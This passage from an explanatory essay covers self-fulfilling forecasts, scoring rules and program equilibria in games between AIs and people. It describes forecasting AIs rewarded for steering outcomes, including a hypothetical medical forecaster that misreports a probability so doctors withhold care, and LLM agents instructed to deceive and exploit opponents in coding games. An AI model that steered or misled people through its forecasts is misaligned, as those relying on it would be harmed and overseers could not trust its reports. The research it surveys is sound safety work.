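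The size of the error depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. If a change in the forecast moves the true probability of a yes-or-no event by at most *L* times as much, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is wrong by at most *L*/2. In the petrol example, *L* is 0.5, so the limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 20. In simulations with straight-line reactions, the worst errors reached this limit for values of *L* up to 0.5.

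Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the 1,000 runs finished. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the correct forecast.

A different scoring rule helps only in some cases. For yes-or-no events, a designer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But these rules penalise the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. With the kind of rule the paper uses, keeping the error in the petrol example below one percentage point would mean penalising a mistake near 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. An AI trained this way might forecast events with probabilities near 1/2 very badly. With three or more outcomes, no proper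 scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. Even for yes-or-no events, if several forecasts would each be correct, the rules favour either the highest or the lowest.

### Training that takes the outcome as given

Many AI systems learn by ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't search directly for the best-scoring forecast. The AI makes a forecast, and once the outcome is known, the training algorithm adjusts the model in the direction that would have reduced the penalty for that outcome. The adjustment doesn't account for the possibility that a different forecast might have led to a different outcome. Researchers call this a *stop-gradient* because the calculation stops before it reaches the forecast's effect on the world.

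In the petrol example, the average adjustment is proportional to the true probability minus the forecast, which is 0.2 − 0.5*p*. It raises forecasts below 0.4 and lowers forecasts above 0.4, so training settles on 0.4, the correct forecast, even though a forecast of 0 would score better. Treutlein and Hudson proved in 2023 that, with a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable under this approach if and only if it is correct.

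If several forecasts are correct, a stop-gradient does not favour the best one. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% moves in small steps to 10%, and one that starts above 60% moves to 90%. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank is probably safe or probably faces a run.

The incentive to steer can also return if the training method changes. Treutlein and Hudson point out that *policy-gradient* methods, which try out different forecasts and reinforce those that score well, reward a forecast for its effect on the outcome. A search that compares training settings by their total score does the same.

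This matters because developers now use policy-gradient methods to train language models to forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) and *FutureWorld* (2026) both describe such training, with rewards based on the Brier score. AlphaBet uses questions whose answers are already known, so the model's forecasts can't affect the answers. But the model may have seen those answers in its original training data, a problem that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. FutureWorld instead uses open questions and rewards the model once the answers are known. If people acted on the forecasts during such training, the model would be rewarded for steering what those people do.

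*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to rule this out with *consequence-invariant* training. The AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, and its developers could not choose between versions of it by comparing the versions' errors after release. The effects of its forecasts could be used to train a later model but not the current one. If several forecasts would be correct, separate code with explicit, audited rules would choose among them, for example by picking the safest. If none would be correct, the code could choose one that came close.

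The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that such training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is low only if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error and training does not happen to favour them much. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not build one. Retraining on later data could still move the forecasts towards a fixed point one model at a time, as on the coast road, so the rules for choosing among fixed points would matter a good deal.

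### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI that only answers questions and is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the AI gets a reward of zero. The AI therefore can't increase its reward by influencing readers, and its best answer is the one that would be correct if nobody read it.

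They trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast, the trained network forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

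This kind of forecast suits warnings. Someone who asks an AI which bridge is likely to collapse wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and hopes to prevent the collapse. But a driver choosing a route wants to know how busy the road will be after other drivers have read the forecast.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The AI learns only from hidden answers, so if the system hides 1% of them, it learns from one question in a hundred. Someone still has to find out the right answer to each of those questions. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors have to test the treatment even when the AI's answer is hidden. People also can't ask another oracle the same question when an answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then forecast what happens after they read the second one's answer.

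*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides answers only in the AI's model of the world, so people can read every real forecast. But the AI then has to work out what would have happened without the forecast, with no hidden forecasts to check this against.

### A forecast for each decision

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because a forecast above 70% lowers their chance of dying to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, with an expected penalty of 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any higher forecast. With a forecast of 70%, the patients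 get no extra care and 90% of them die.

The AI could instead give a forecast for each decision, 90% without extra care and 20% with it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such forecasts can always be correct if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. This might not hold if, for example, nurses who read a high forecast also watched the patient more closely. In the expense office, the AI could forecast padding for each audit rate the employer might publish, and the owner could then choose the 34% rule.

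This doesn't remove the incentive to steer, because the AI's score depends only on its forecast for the decision people make. Suppose it correctly reports a 90% chance of death without extra care, but falsely reports 95% with it, when the true chance is 20%. The doctors withhold the care, and the AI's expected penalty is 0.09. If it had reported the 20%, they would have provided the care, and its expected penalty would have been 0.16. Nobody discovers that the 95% was false, because the doctors never try the extra care. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such problems in general.

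One solution they describe is to reward the AI mainly for how well the decision turns out. A bonus for accuracy, too small to change which decision earns the most reward, then encourages it to report the correct probability. But someone has to put a value on every outcome, including a patient's death, and know the smallest difference in expected value between any two decisions.

Another solution is to score only the error in the forecast, without the penalty for unpredictability. To estimate how unpredictable the event was, the scorer needs outcomes from at least two comparable cases for each decision, all under the same forecast, so this method can't score a forecast of a one-off event. In the petrol example, a forecast of 0 would get a penalty of 0.04, and the correct forecast of 0.4 would get none. If 0.5 and 0.9 were both correct, they would score equally well, so the AI would no longer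 gain by causing shortages, but it would have no reason to avoid them either.

### Two AIs in competition

Hudson's solution is to have two AIs forecast the outcome of each decision and to score each AI by how much better it does than the other. Suppose both falsely report a 95% chance of death with extra care and correctly report 90% without it. The doctors withhold the care, and both AIs score zero because they tie.

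If one of them reports the true 20% instead, the doctors provide the care, because under Hudson's rule they use the more favourable forecast for each option. The honest AI has an expected penalty of 0.16 and the other has 0.72, so the honest AI gains 0.56 and the other loses the same amount. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium. Steering the doctors towards a more predictable option doesn't help either AI, because it makes the task easier for both.

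Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium and that the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and options alike, only competitive rules of this kind can achieve both results. The method also works with many options, because the decision-maker can divide them into two groups, discard one and repeat, which finds the best of 1,000 options in about ten comparisons.

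The proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities and that each treats the other's forecast as fixed. If two copies of the same model expected always to give the same answer, they would tie whether they lied or not, so neither would expect to gain from honesty. The decision-maker must also describe the options in enough detail. In one of Hudson's examples, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about individual dishes. The AI could then steer her towards a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal.

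### A predictor with no model of itself

An AI that doesn't represent its own influence might seem unable to make self-fulfilling forecasts, except by accident. John_Maxwell (2019) argued something like this in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a response to Demski's story. Learning algorithms generally treat data about themselves like any other data. A stock analyst writing a column might look for a forecast that would still be correct after investors read it, but a program wouldn't do this unless someone added that step.

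In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy described a simple case where no such step is needed. An AI repeatedly forecasts either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to how often it thinks each happens. It assumes its forecasts have no effect, but when it forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it forecasts B, B always happens. If half of its forecasts are B, then B happens 50.5% of the time. The AI therefore raises its estimate for B and forecasts it more often, which makes B more common. It eventually forecasts B every time and is always right.

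John_Maxwell listed other ways this could happen in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, published a month later. If an AI believes that some predictor, perhaps another AI, is always right, it might keep revising its account of the future until that predictor's forecast matches what follows. People might also ask an AI the same question repeatedly, with each answer allowing for their reaction to the last, until the answer stops changing. As a remedy, John_Maxwell suggests asking the AI what would happen if people ignored its forecast, and then what would happen if they took a particular action.

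In these cases, an AI reaches a self-fulfilling forecast without comparing the scores of different possible futures. The resulting future may still be harmful, but it doesn't have to be the most predictable one available. The incentive to make the world more predictable appears when something selects forecasts, or the models that make them, by their scores.

### What trained systems have done

The proofs by Oesterheld and colleagues identify the best-scoring forecast, but they don't show that a trained AI would find it. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a very simple setting. A learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one made that prediction worse but made the other number perfectly predictable in the next round.

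Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This often favoured learners that made the bad prediction, although the scoring rule was the same. In a simulated news service, the same kind of training produced recommenders that changed users' interests sooner, faster and more.

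The researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier changes. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. A designer who relies on gradient descent to prevent steering should therefore also check how the developers choose between finished models.

Hudson trained small models to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user. The training accounted for how the forecasts changed the user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions the user chose but eventually less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also reduced steering that the model had already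 learned, and did so faster and further than training in which forecasts had no influence.

Krueger's and Hudson's experiments deliberately included an incentive to steer, so they show that a model can learn to exploit one, but not how often this happens in practice. The 2026 work on training language models to forecast mainly concerns accuracy. For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with different scoring rules on 965 new questions. The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained with a logarithmic score was the best calibrated.

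Predictions can also come true by becoming part of an AI's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI behaves. No scoring rule rewarded the models for matching these descriptions, but adding text about AI acting against people's intentions made them act this way more often. Adding text about well-behaved AI cut their rate of such behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

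## How can programs simulate each other without running forever?

One program can sometimes predict another by running it and looking at the result, without any training or scoring rule. This stops working when the other program also tries to predict the first by running it.

Suppose the employee uses a program to file her expense claims, and she and her employer let that program and the auditing AI run each other. Her program runs the AI and pads the claim if the AI doesn't audit. The AI runs her program and audits if it pads. So the AI starts her program, which starts the AI, which starts her program again, and neither ever returns an answer. A faster computer wouldn't help, and there is no right answer to find, because the audit game has no equilibrium without randomising.

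In other games, consistent answers exist but the programs never reach them. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. A program that runs its opponent and copies the result would remove the incentive to defect, because an opponent would score 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If two such programs play each other, both cooperating and both defecting would be consistent outcomes, but each program keeps running the other and never makes a choice.

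### Comparing source code

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other programs' source code and chooses an action. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a *program equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium of such a game, so no player could gain by changing only their own program.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. The program always halts because it reads the other program without running it. Tennenholtz traces this double use of a program, as instructions and as a file, to von Neumann, who also worked on the Holmes and Moriarty problem.

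Tennenholtz also proved that programs like this can support a wide range of outcomes, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second program would defect against any other program.

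In the audit, the employee could submit an always-honest filing program. The auditing AI would skip the audit if it recognised that program and audit otherwise. She couldn't gain by switching programs, and the owner would lose nothing, instead of losing 3.4 per claim under the published audit rule. But the theorem also allows an equilibrium in which her program pads almost one claim in five and nobody audits. The theorem doesn't show which equilibrium the two sides would reach.

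Comparing text is also very brittle. In an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist points out that one extra space is enough to make the programs defect, and so is writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of the same rule with the cooperation case first. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that follow the same rule but defect against each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

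Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, once entered a tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for a string that effectively promised cooperation. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament whose winner, he thinks, contained the words other programs looked for but defected anyway.

### A program that sometimes stops

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, however its opponent's code is written. It is now usually called the *ε-grounded FairBot*, where ε is a small probability. It has three lines:

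1. With probability ε, cooperate and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the other player's program, with this program as its opponent.
3. Do whatever that program did.

The first line ends the chain. Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. Each copy has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs the other copy. The chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or 20, and the chance that it is still going after 100 runs is about 0.6%. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies this, and so on back to the beginning, so two copies always cooperate.

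The other two lines protect the program from exploitation. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only with probability ε. That opponent gets an average of 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is 1.2 when ε is 0.05. It would have got 3 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by always defecting as long as ε is at most 1/2.

An opponent that defects occasionally is harder to deter, because the simulated run may cooperate when the real one defects. If ε is 0.4, an opponent that defects at random one time in six gets slightly more than 3 on average. Deterring occasional defection as well requires ε to be at most 1/3. This limit depends on the payoffs, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a version in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

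Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Stopping at random makes every run look the same. Stopping after a fixed number of runs would also end the chain, but the programs would have to pass a counter along, and an opponent that could read the counter could detect when it was being simulated.

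A drawback is that the program also cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, even though it could get 5 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be a mistake if a skilled player wrote the opponent. Such a player might sometimes submit a program that always cooperates, and sometimes submit one that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first. A program that defects against the first would then lose the cooperation of the second.

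Stopping at random doesn't solve the audit game. If the employee's filing program and the auditing AI each had a 5% chance of acting without simulating the other, both would halt, but the program would pad about half the claims and the AI would audit about half. The owner would lose about 17 per claim on average and the employee about 11, both worse than in the ordinary equilibrium. Copying works in the prisoner's dilemma because both sides gain by matching each other's cooperation.

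### Three or more programs

With three players, the ε-grounded program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the other programs to find out whether they cooperate. Each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, and the tenth layer of simulations contains about 613 runs on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if ε is below 1/2, the chance that the process ever ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% here. Raising ε to 1/2 or more would make the process end, but the program would then cooperate without running the others at least half the time.

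In some games, a program only needs to simulate one of the other players' programs, chosen at random. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a program that detects a defection can defect too, which hurts everyone, so it doesn't need to identify who defected first. This approach fails if a program can punish only by taking money from one of the other players and giving it to the third. If it simulates one player's program and detects a defection, it can't determine whether that player defected first or was punishing the third.

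Cooper and her co-authors solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Each program looks for the first number below ε, which is the fourth, so the real programs are at step 4. Each real program then simulates all three programs, including itself, at steps 3, 2 and 1 by removing the first one, two or three numbers from the list. At step 1, the first number on the list is below ε, so every program acts without simulating anything. The process ends because each simulation is at an earlier step than the program that started it.

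This also gives each program a history of what everyone did at earlier steps. A program at step 3 has no information about whether there is a step 4, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. It can use strategies that depend on the whole history, such as never cooperating again after one defection, while the original ε-grounded program receives only one action. Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs can support any outcome that gives every player more than the other players could limit them to.

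The programs finish with probability 1, but their average running time is infinite if at least two of them use an ε below 1/2. The number of runs at least doubles with each step, while the chance of reaching another step falls only slightly, so rare, very long calculations make the average infinite. With three players, a program at step 4 sets off 63 runs, and a program at step 20, which is the average step when ε is 0.05, sets off about 275 billion. Nearly all of these are repeats, because each step has only three different runs. A program that stores its results needs 9 runs at step 4 and 57 at step 20, and its average running time is finite as long as the strategy is quick to compute.

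The results on running time still hold if each program has its own private list of random numbers, but the programs can no longer coordinate a punishment. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, so the lawyer can stop a defector only if both of the others hire him.

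Suppose one pirate's program uses its private random numbers to defect three times in four. The other two simulate it with their own numbers, so each detects a defection at most three times in four. Their results are independent of each other and of what the pirate really does. If they hire the lawyer whenever they detect a defection, both do so only 9 times in 16. The defector then gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. The paper proves that without shared random numbers, programs that only simulate one another cannot make full cooperation an equilibrium here.

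Private lists are enough in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. Players could also create a shared list themselves. Each would include a random number in their program, and the programs would combine these numbers into the list. If the others choose their numbers at random, no player can bias the list by changing their own.

### Watching the same simulation

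The programs could also watch one simulation together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes a hypothetical device that shows two AI agents a simulation of themselves in the same situation. If the simulated agents have no such device, an agent that sees a simulation knows that it is itself real and that its choice can't affect the other agent, so it still defects.

In *recursive joint simulation*, the simulated agents also have the device, and so do the agents they watch. Each attempt to start another simulation has a small chance, such as 1%, of failing. When one fails, the agents at that deepest level act without seeing anything. The pair above them sees what they did and then acts, the next pair sees what both pairs did, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' choices count.

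Suppose each agent defects if it has seen a defection and cooperates otherwise. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, in which case it gets 5 by defecting. In the other 99% of cases, it is in a simulation, its defection makes the agents above it defect, and the real agents get 1 each. Defecting therefore yields 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

The paper proves that this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Each round of the repeated game counts 1% less than the one before, and each further level of simulation is 1% less likely to be the real one, so each choice has the same weight in both games. Known results about repeated games therefore apply here too, including unwelcome ones. For example, one agent could demand to defect unpunished whenever the number of simulations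 they have seen is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect if the other refuses. The victim would get about 2.7 on average and the extorter 3.2, but the victim would still do better by accepting than by getting 1 from mutual defection.

### Proving instead of running

A program can also reason about another program without running it. Oesterheld's 2022 note describes a program, published by Barasz and colleagues in 2014, that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

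Two copies of this program can escape the circle described earlier because of a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. To prove that the second copy cooperates, the first seems to have to show that the second will find a proof about the first, and so on. But by Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. This is surprising because such systems can't generally prove that everything they prove is true.

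*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies Löb's theorem to the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". If the statement is provable, the program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this implication from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

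The theorem avoids an endless chain by using one sentence that refers to itself, much as "we both know that this whole sentence is true" can replace the layers of common knowledge. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then the copies cooperate". Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable. Together, S and the fact that it is provable give a proof that the copies cooperate, so the copies find that proof and cooperate. This shows that if S is provable, the copies cooperate, which is what S states. The argument has therefore proved S, and since S is provable, the copies cooperate.

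Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it can produce a bad outcome just as easily. Suppose a program instead searched for a proof that its opponent would defect, defected if it found one, and otherwise cooperated. By the same argument, it would defect against its copy. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and which one occurs depends on what the programmer tells the program to look for.

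No program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, so an unlimited search might never end. Andrew Critch showed that the program can search only proofs up to a certain length and still cooperate with its copy, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs don't need to use the same limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* finds that many different pairs of programs can cooperate this way if both programs follow a principle of fairness.

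Programs that search for proofs can also cooperate with programs that simulate. Oesterheld shows this for the ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates immediately or copies its opponent. If the proof-based program can prove that the FairBot cooperates, it cooperates too, and the FairBot copies it. The statement that the FairBot cooperates is therefore true if it is provable, so Löb's theorem applies again. A more cautious program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would very likely defect against a program that always defects. It can therefore exploit opponents that always cooperate.

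| Program | Against its exact copy | Against the same program, reworded | Against one that always defects | Against one that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares text | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | cooperates | cooperates | defects 95% of the time | cooperates |
| Searches for a proof | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
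| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. Simulation only requires a way to run the network, so it seems more promising for current AI systems.

### When one side is a person

People don't have source code that an AI can run or prove things about. An AI can only run a model of a person, which may be wrong. Suppose an AI plays the prisoner's dilemma with a woman by running a model of her and copying the model's choice. If the model matches her real choice with probability *q*, whether she cooperates or defects, she gets 3*q* on average by cooperating and 5(1 − *q*) + *q* by defecting. She does better by cooperating only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

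The model has to distinguish the people who will defect from those who won't, and high accuracy across a population doesn't guarantee that it can. If 90% of people cooperate, a model that predicts cooperation for everyone is right 90% of the time, but anyone who defects against it gets 5. Simulating a program makes this distinction automatically, because the simulation runs the same program that makes the real choice.

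The person also needs a reason to believe that the AI will respond to her choice. She may be unable to read its code, and the company could show her one program and run another. She might also believe too readily. In Naito and Shirado's experiments, many people gave up a dollar because they thought an AI had predicted their choice, though it had made no real prediction.

Institutions are easier to inspect than individuals. Oesterheld told Filan that laws and constitutions work somewhat like source code, and that a policy of never negotiating with terrorists is like a line in a program. An employer that publishes its audit rule is therefore closer to a player in a program game than its employee is. The employee could join the game by committing to a filing program that the auditing AI can read, but she could not then change the claim.

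### Language models that read each other's code

A person who can't read an AI's code could ask another AI to read it for her. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models do this, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

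The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Hiding the names of the strategies made little difference (88.0%), and replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string reduced its accuracy only to 84.2%. It was therefore following the code's logic, not just recognising famous strategies by name. Other models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code.

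These scores are above the 71% that would make cooperation worthwhile in the example of the woman and the AI, but that threshold applies separately to people who cooperate and people who defect, while the scores combine both kinds of program. The models were also less accurate on programs that make random choices, such as the ε-grounded FairBot. The test included code with meaningless names, but not code written to deceive its readers, which a company might use to mislead the woman.

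Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program that could read its opponent's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before writing the next program, each agent could read the one its opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

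The agents allowed to deceive made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, and only they used feints. But they didn't score much better than their opponents. The agents that had to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and they were the main ones to imitate an opponent's program directly. Results were similar in a less familiar game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take the other side's coins.

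Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that such agents can reach approximate program equilibria. They cite earlier work in which agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate even though they could inspect each other, so transparency alone may not be enough. In the coding games, the same model wrote both sides' programs, which may have made the opponent's code unusually easy to understand. A person who writes or chooses a program to deal with an AI wouldn't have that advantage.

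## Can agents that learn come to predict each other exactly?

A person and an AI that can't read each other's code can still learn from each other's past choices. With enough experience, each might come to predict the other as well as anyone could. But according to an old philosophical argument, some people may always escape prediction simply because they want to.

### Someone who always does the opposite

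Suppose an AI tells a woman whether she will turn left or right, and she then does the opposite. Either prediction would be false. The AI could still write down a correct prediction and hide it from her, so this seems to limit only what the AI can announce.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that hiding a prediction from a person doesn't guarantee that it will come true. He imagined a person who wants to falsify any prediction about her, has all the information the predictor has, and has time to work out what it implies. If the information implied that she would turn left, she would see this and turn right. The information must therefore contain a mistake or imply no prediction. The argument doesn't depend on anything special about human minds, and Scriven pointed out that it would be simple to program a computer with the same aim. He concluded that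 someone might be able to explain such a choice exactly afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted it.

An observer who reverses the AI's prediction may still fail to predict her. Scriven answered that if she also had the observer's information, she could set out to falsify the observer's prediction instead. With two options, she can't falsify both predictions when they disagree, but the observer doesn't know which one she will try to falsify. Predicting how often she will turn left doesn't help either. If the AI predicts that she will turn left 70% of the time, she can do it 30% of the time.

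*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) pointed out a hidden assumption, that both sides have time to finish their calculations. Suppose the AI has to follow the woman's reasoning to predict her, which takes at least a second longer than the reasoning itself. She has to repeat the AI's calculation to find out what it predicts, which takes at least a second longer than that calculation. They can't both finish, because each would have to take longer than the other. If the AI finishes and she runs out of time, she never learns the prediction and it comes true. If the AI runs out of time, it can only guess.

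For any given contrarian, there could be a predictor with enough time, and vice versa. Scriven needed a pair who both have enough time against each other, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think such a pair is possible. Letting the contrarian take as long as she likes doesn't save the argument, because if the predictor can do the same, neither ever stops. Their reply seems right, though they accept the weaker conclusion that no single predictor can succeed against every possible person.

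The *halting problem* in computer science has the same structure. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite. Because the predictor must always give an answer, and this program would make that answer false, no such predictor can exist. A real program that attempted these predictions could run forever on this case, much as Lewis and Richardson's predictor runs out of time. But Turing's proof doesn't rule out predicting whether a particular program will stop, and most programs don't use predictions of their own behavior.

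### A grain of truth

A learning AI only has to learn to predict the people it deals with. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which players in a repeated game learn to predict each other.

Each player starts with a probability for each strategy the others might use. A strategy here is a complete rule for what to do after any sequence of earlier rounds, so it includes how a player reacts to what she learns. After every round, the players update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and they always choose what they expect to give them the best results over time. If their initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, each player comes to predict future play accurately. Eventually they play almost as they would in an approximate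 Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

Suppose an AI starts by giving the employee's true strategy a probability of one in 1,000. Whatever claims she files, the AI then gives the whole sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that her true strategy gives it. If the AI's forecasts stayed noticeably worse than the true odds, the probability it gives the sequence would eventually fall below that minimum. Its total error over her entire future is therefore at most about 10 bits on average, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000 and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin flip. Once both sides forecast accurately, each side's best response to its forecast is also nearly a best response to what the other side is actually doing.

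*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player expects the other either to cooperate forever or to switch to permanent defection at some round, and to switch sooner if anyone defects before then. If a player thinks the other will probably start defecting in round 20, her best plan may be to start in round 19. The other player already considers that plan possible, so the grain of truth condition holds. Depending on their initial beliefs, the players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. They predict each other correctly in both cases, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good result.

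### Why learners surprise each other

In that example, the best response to beliefs about the list is always on the list. This is much harder to arrange when one side wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match, as in the audit. The simplest such game is *matching pennies*, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds.

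Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, supposes that each player considers three possibilities: the other player always shows heads, always shows tails, or flips a fair coin every time. Say a woman wins if the coins match, an AI wins if they differ, and both show heads in the first round. She now thinks the AI is more likely than before to be a player who always shows heads, so she shows heads again. The AI draws the same conclusion about her and switches to tails.

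Of her three possibilities, only a fair coin could have produced heads and then tails. She is now certain that the AI is flipping a coin, which makes heads as good a choice as tails, so she stays with heads. The AI sees heads every time and keeps showing tails, so she loses every later round while remaining certain that the AI is choosing at random. In the other three possible openings, too, one player switches after the first round and wins every later round, while the other takes that player's moves for coin flips.

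The woman used Bayes' rule correctly, but her three possibilities did not include the AI's real strategy, which was to react to her first move. Even players who want the same thing can get stuck this way. Suppose the person and the assistant who share two folders consider the same three kinds of strategy. If she looks in Reports on the first day and the assistant uses Drafts, both may switch on the second day. Each then concludes that the other is choosing at random and has no reason to switch again, so they could miss each other every day.

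A longer list of possibilities doesn't solve the problem in general. Nachbar considers lists that treat both players alike and include simple variations of each strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, as well as a non-random version of every strategy that randomises. He proves that in matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs allow the players to learn to predict every strategy on the lists while also having best responses that are on the lists.

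The reason is that for any non-random strategy the woman might use, some other strategy beats it in every round. A list that treats the players alike will include that other strategy as something the AI might do. If she could learn to predict it, she wouldn't keep using a strategy that always loses to it. Her best response must therefore be more complicated than anything on the list. Adding that response to the list makes her new best response more complicated still.

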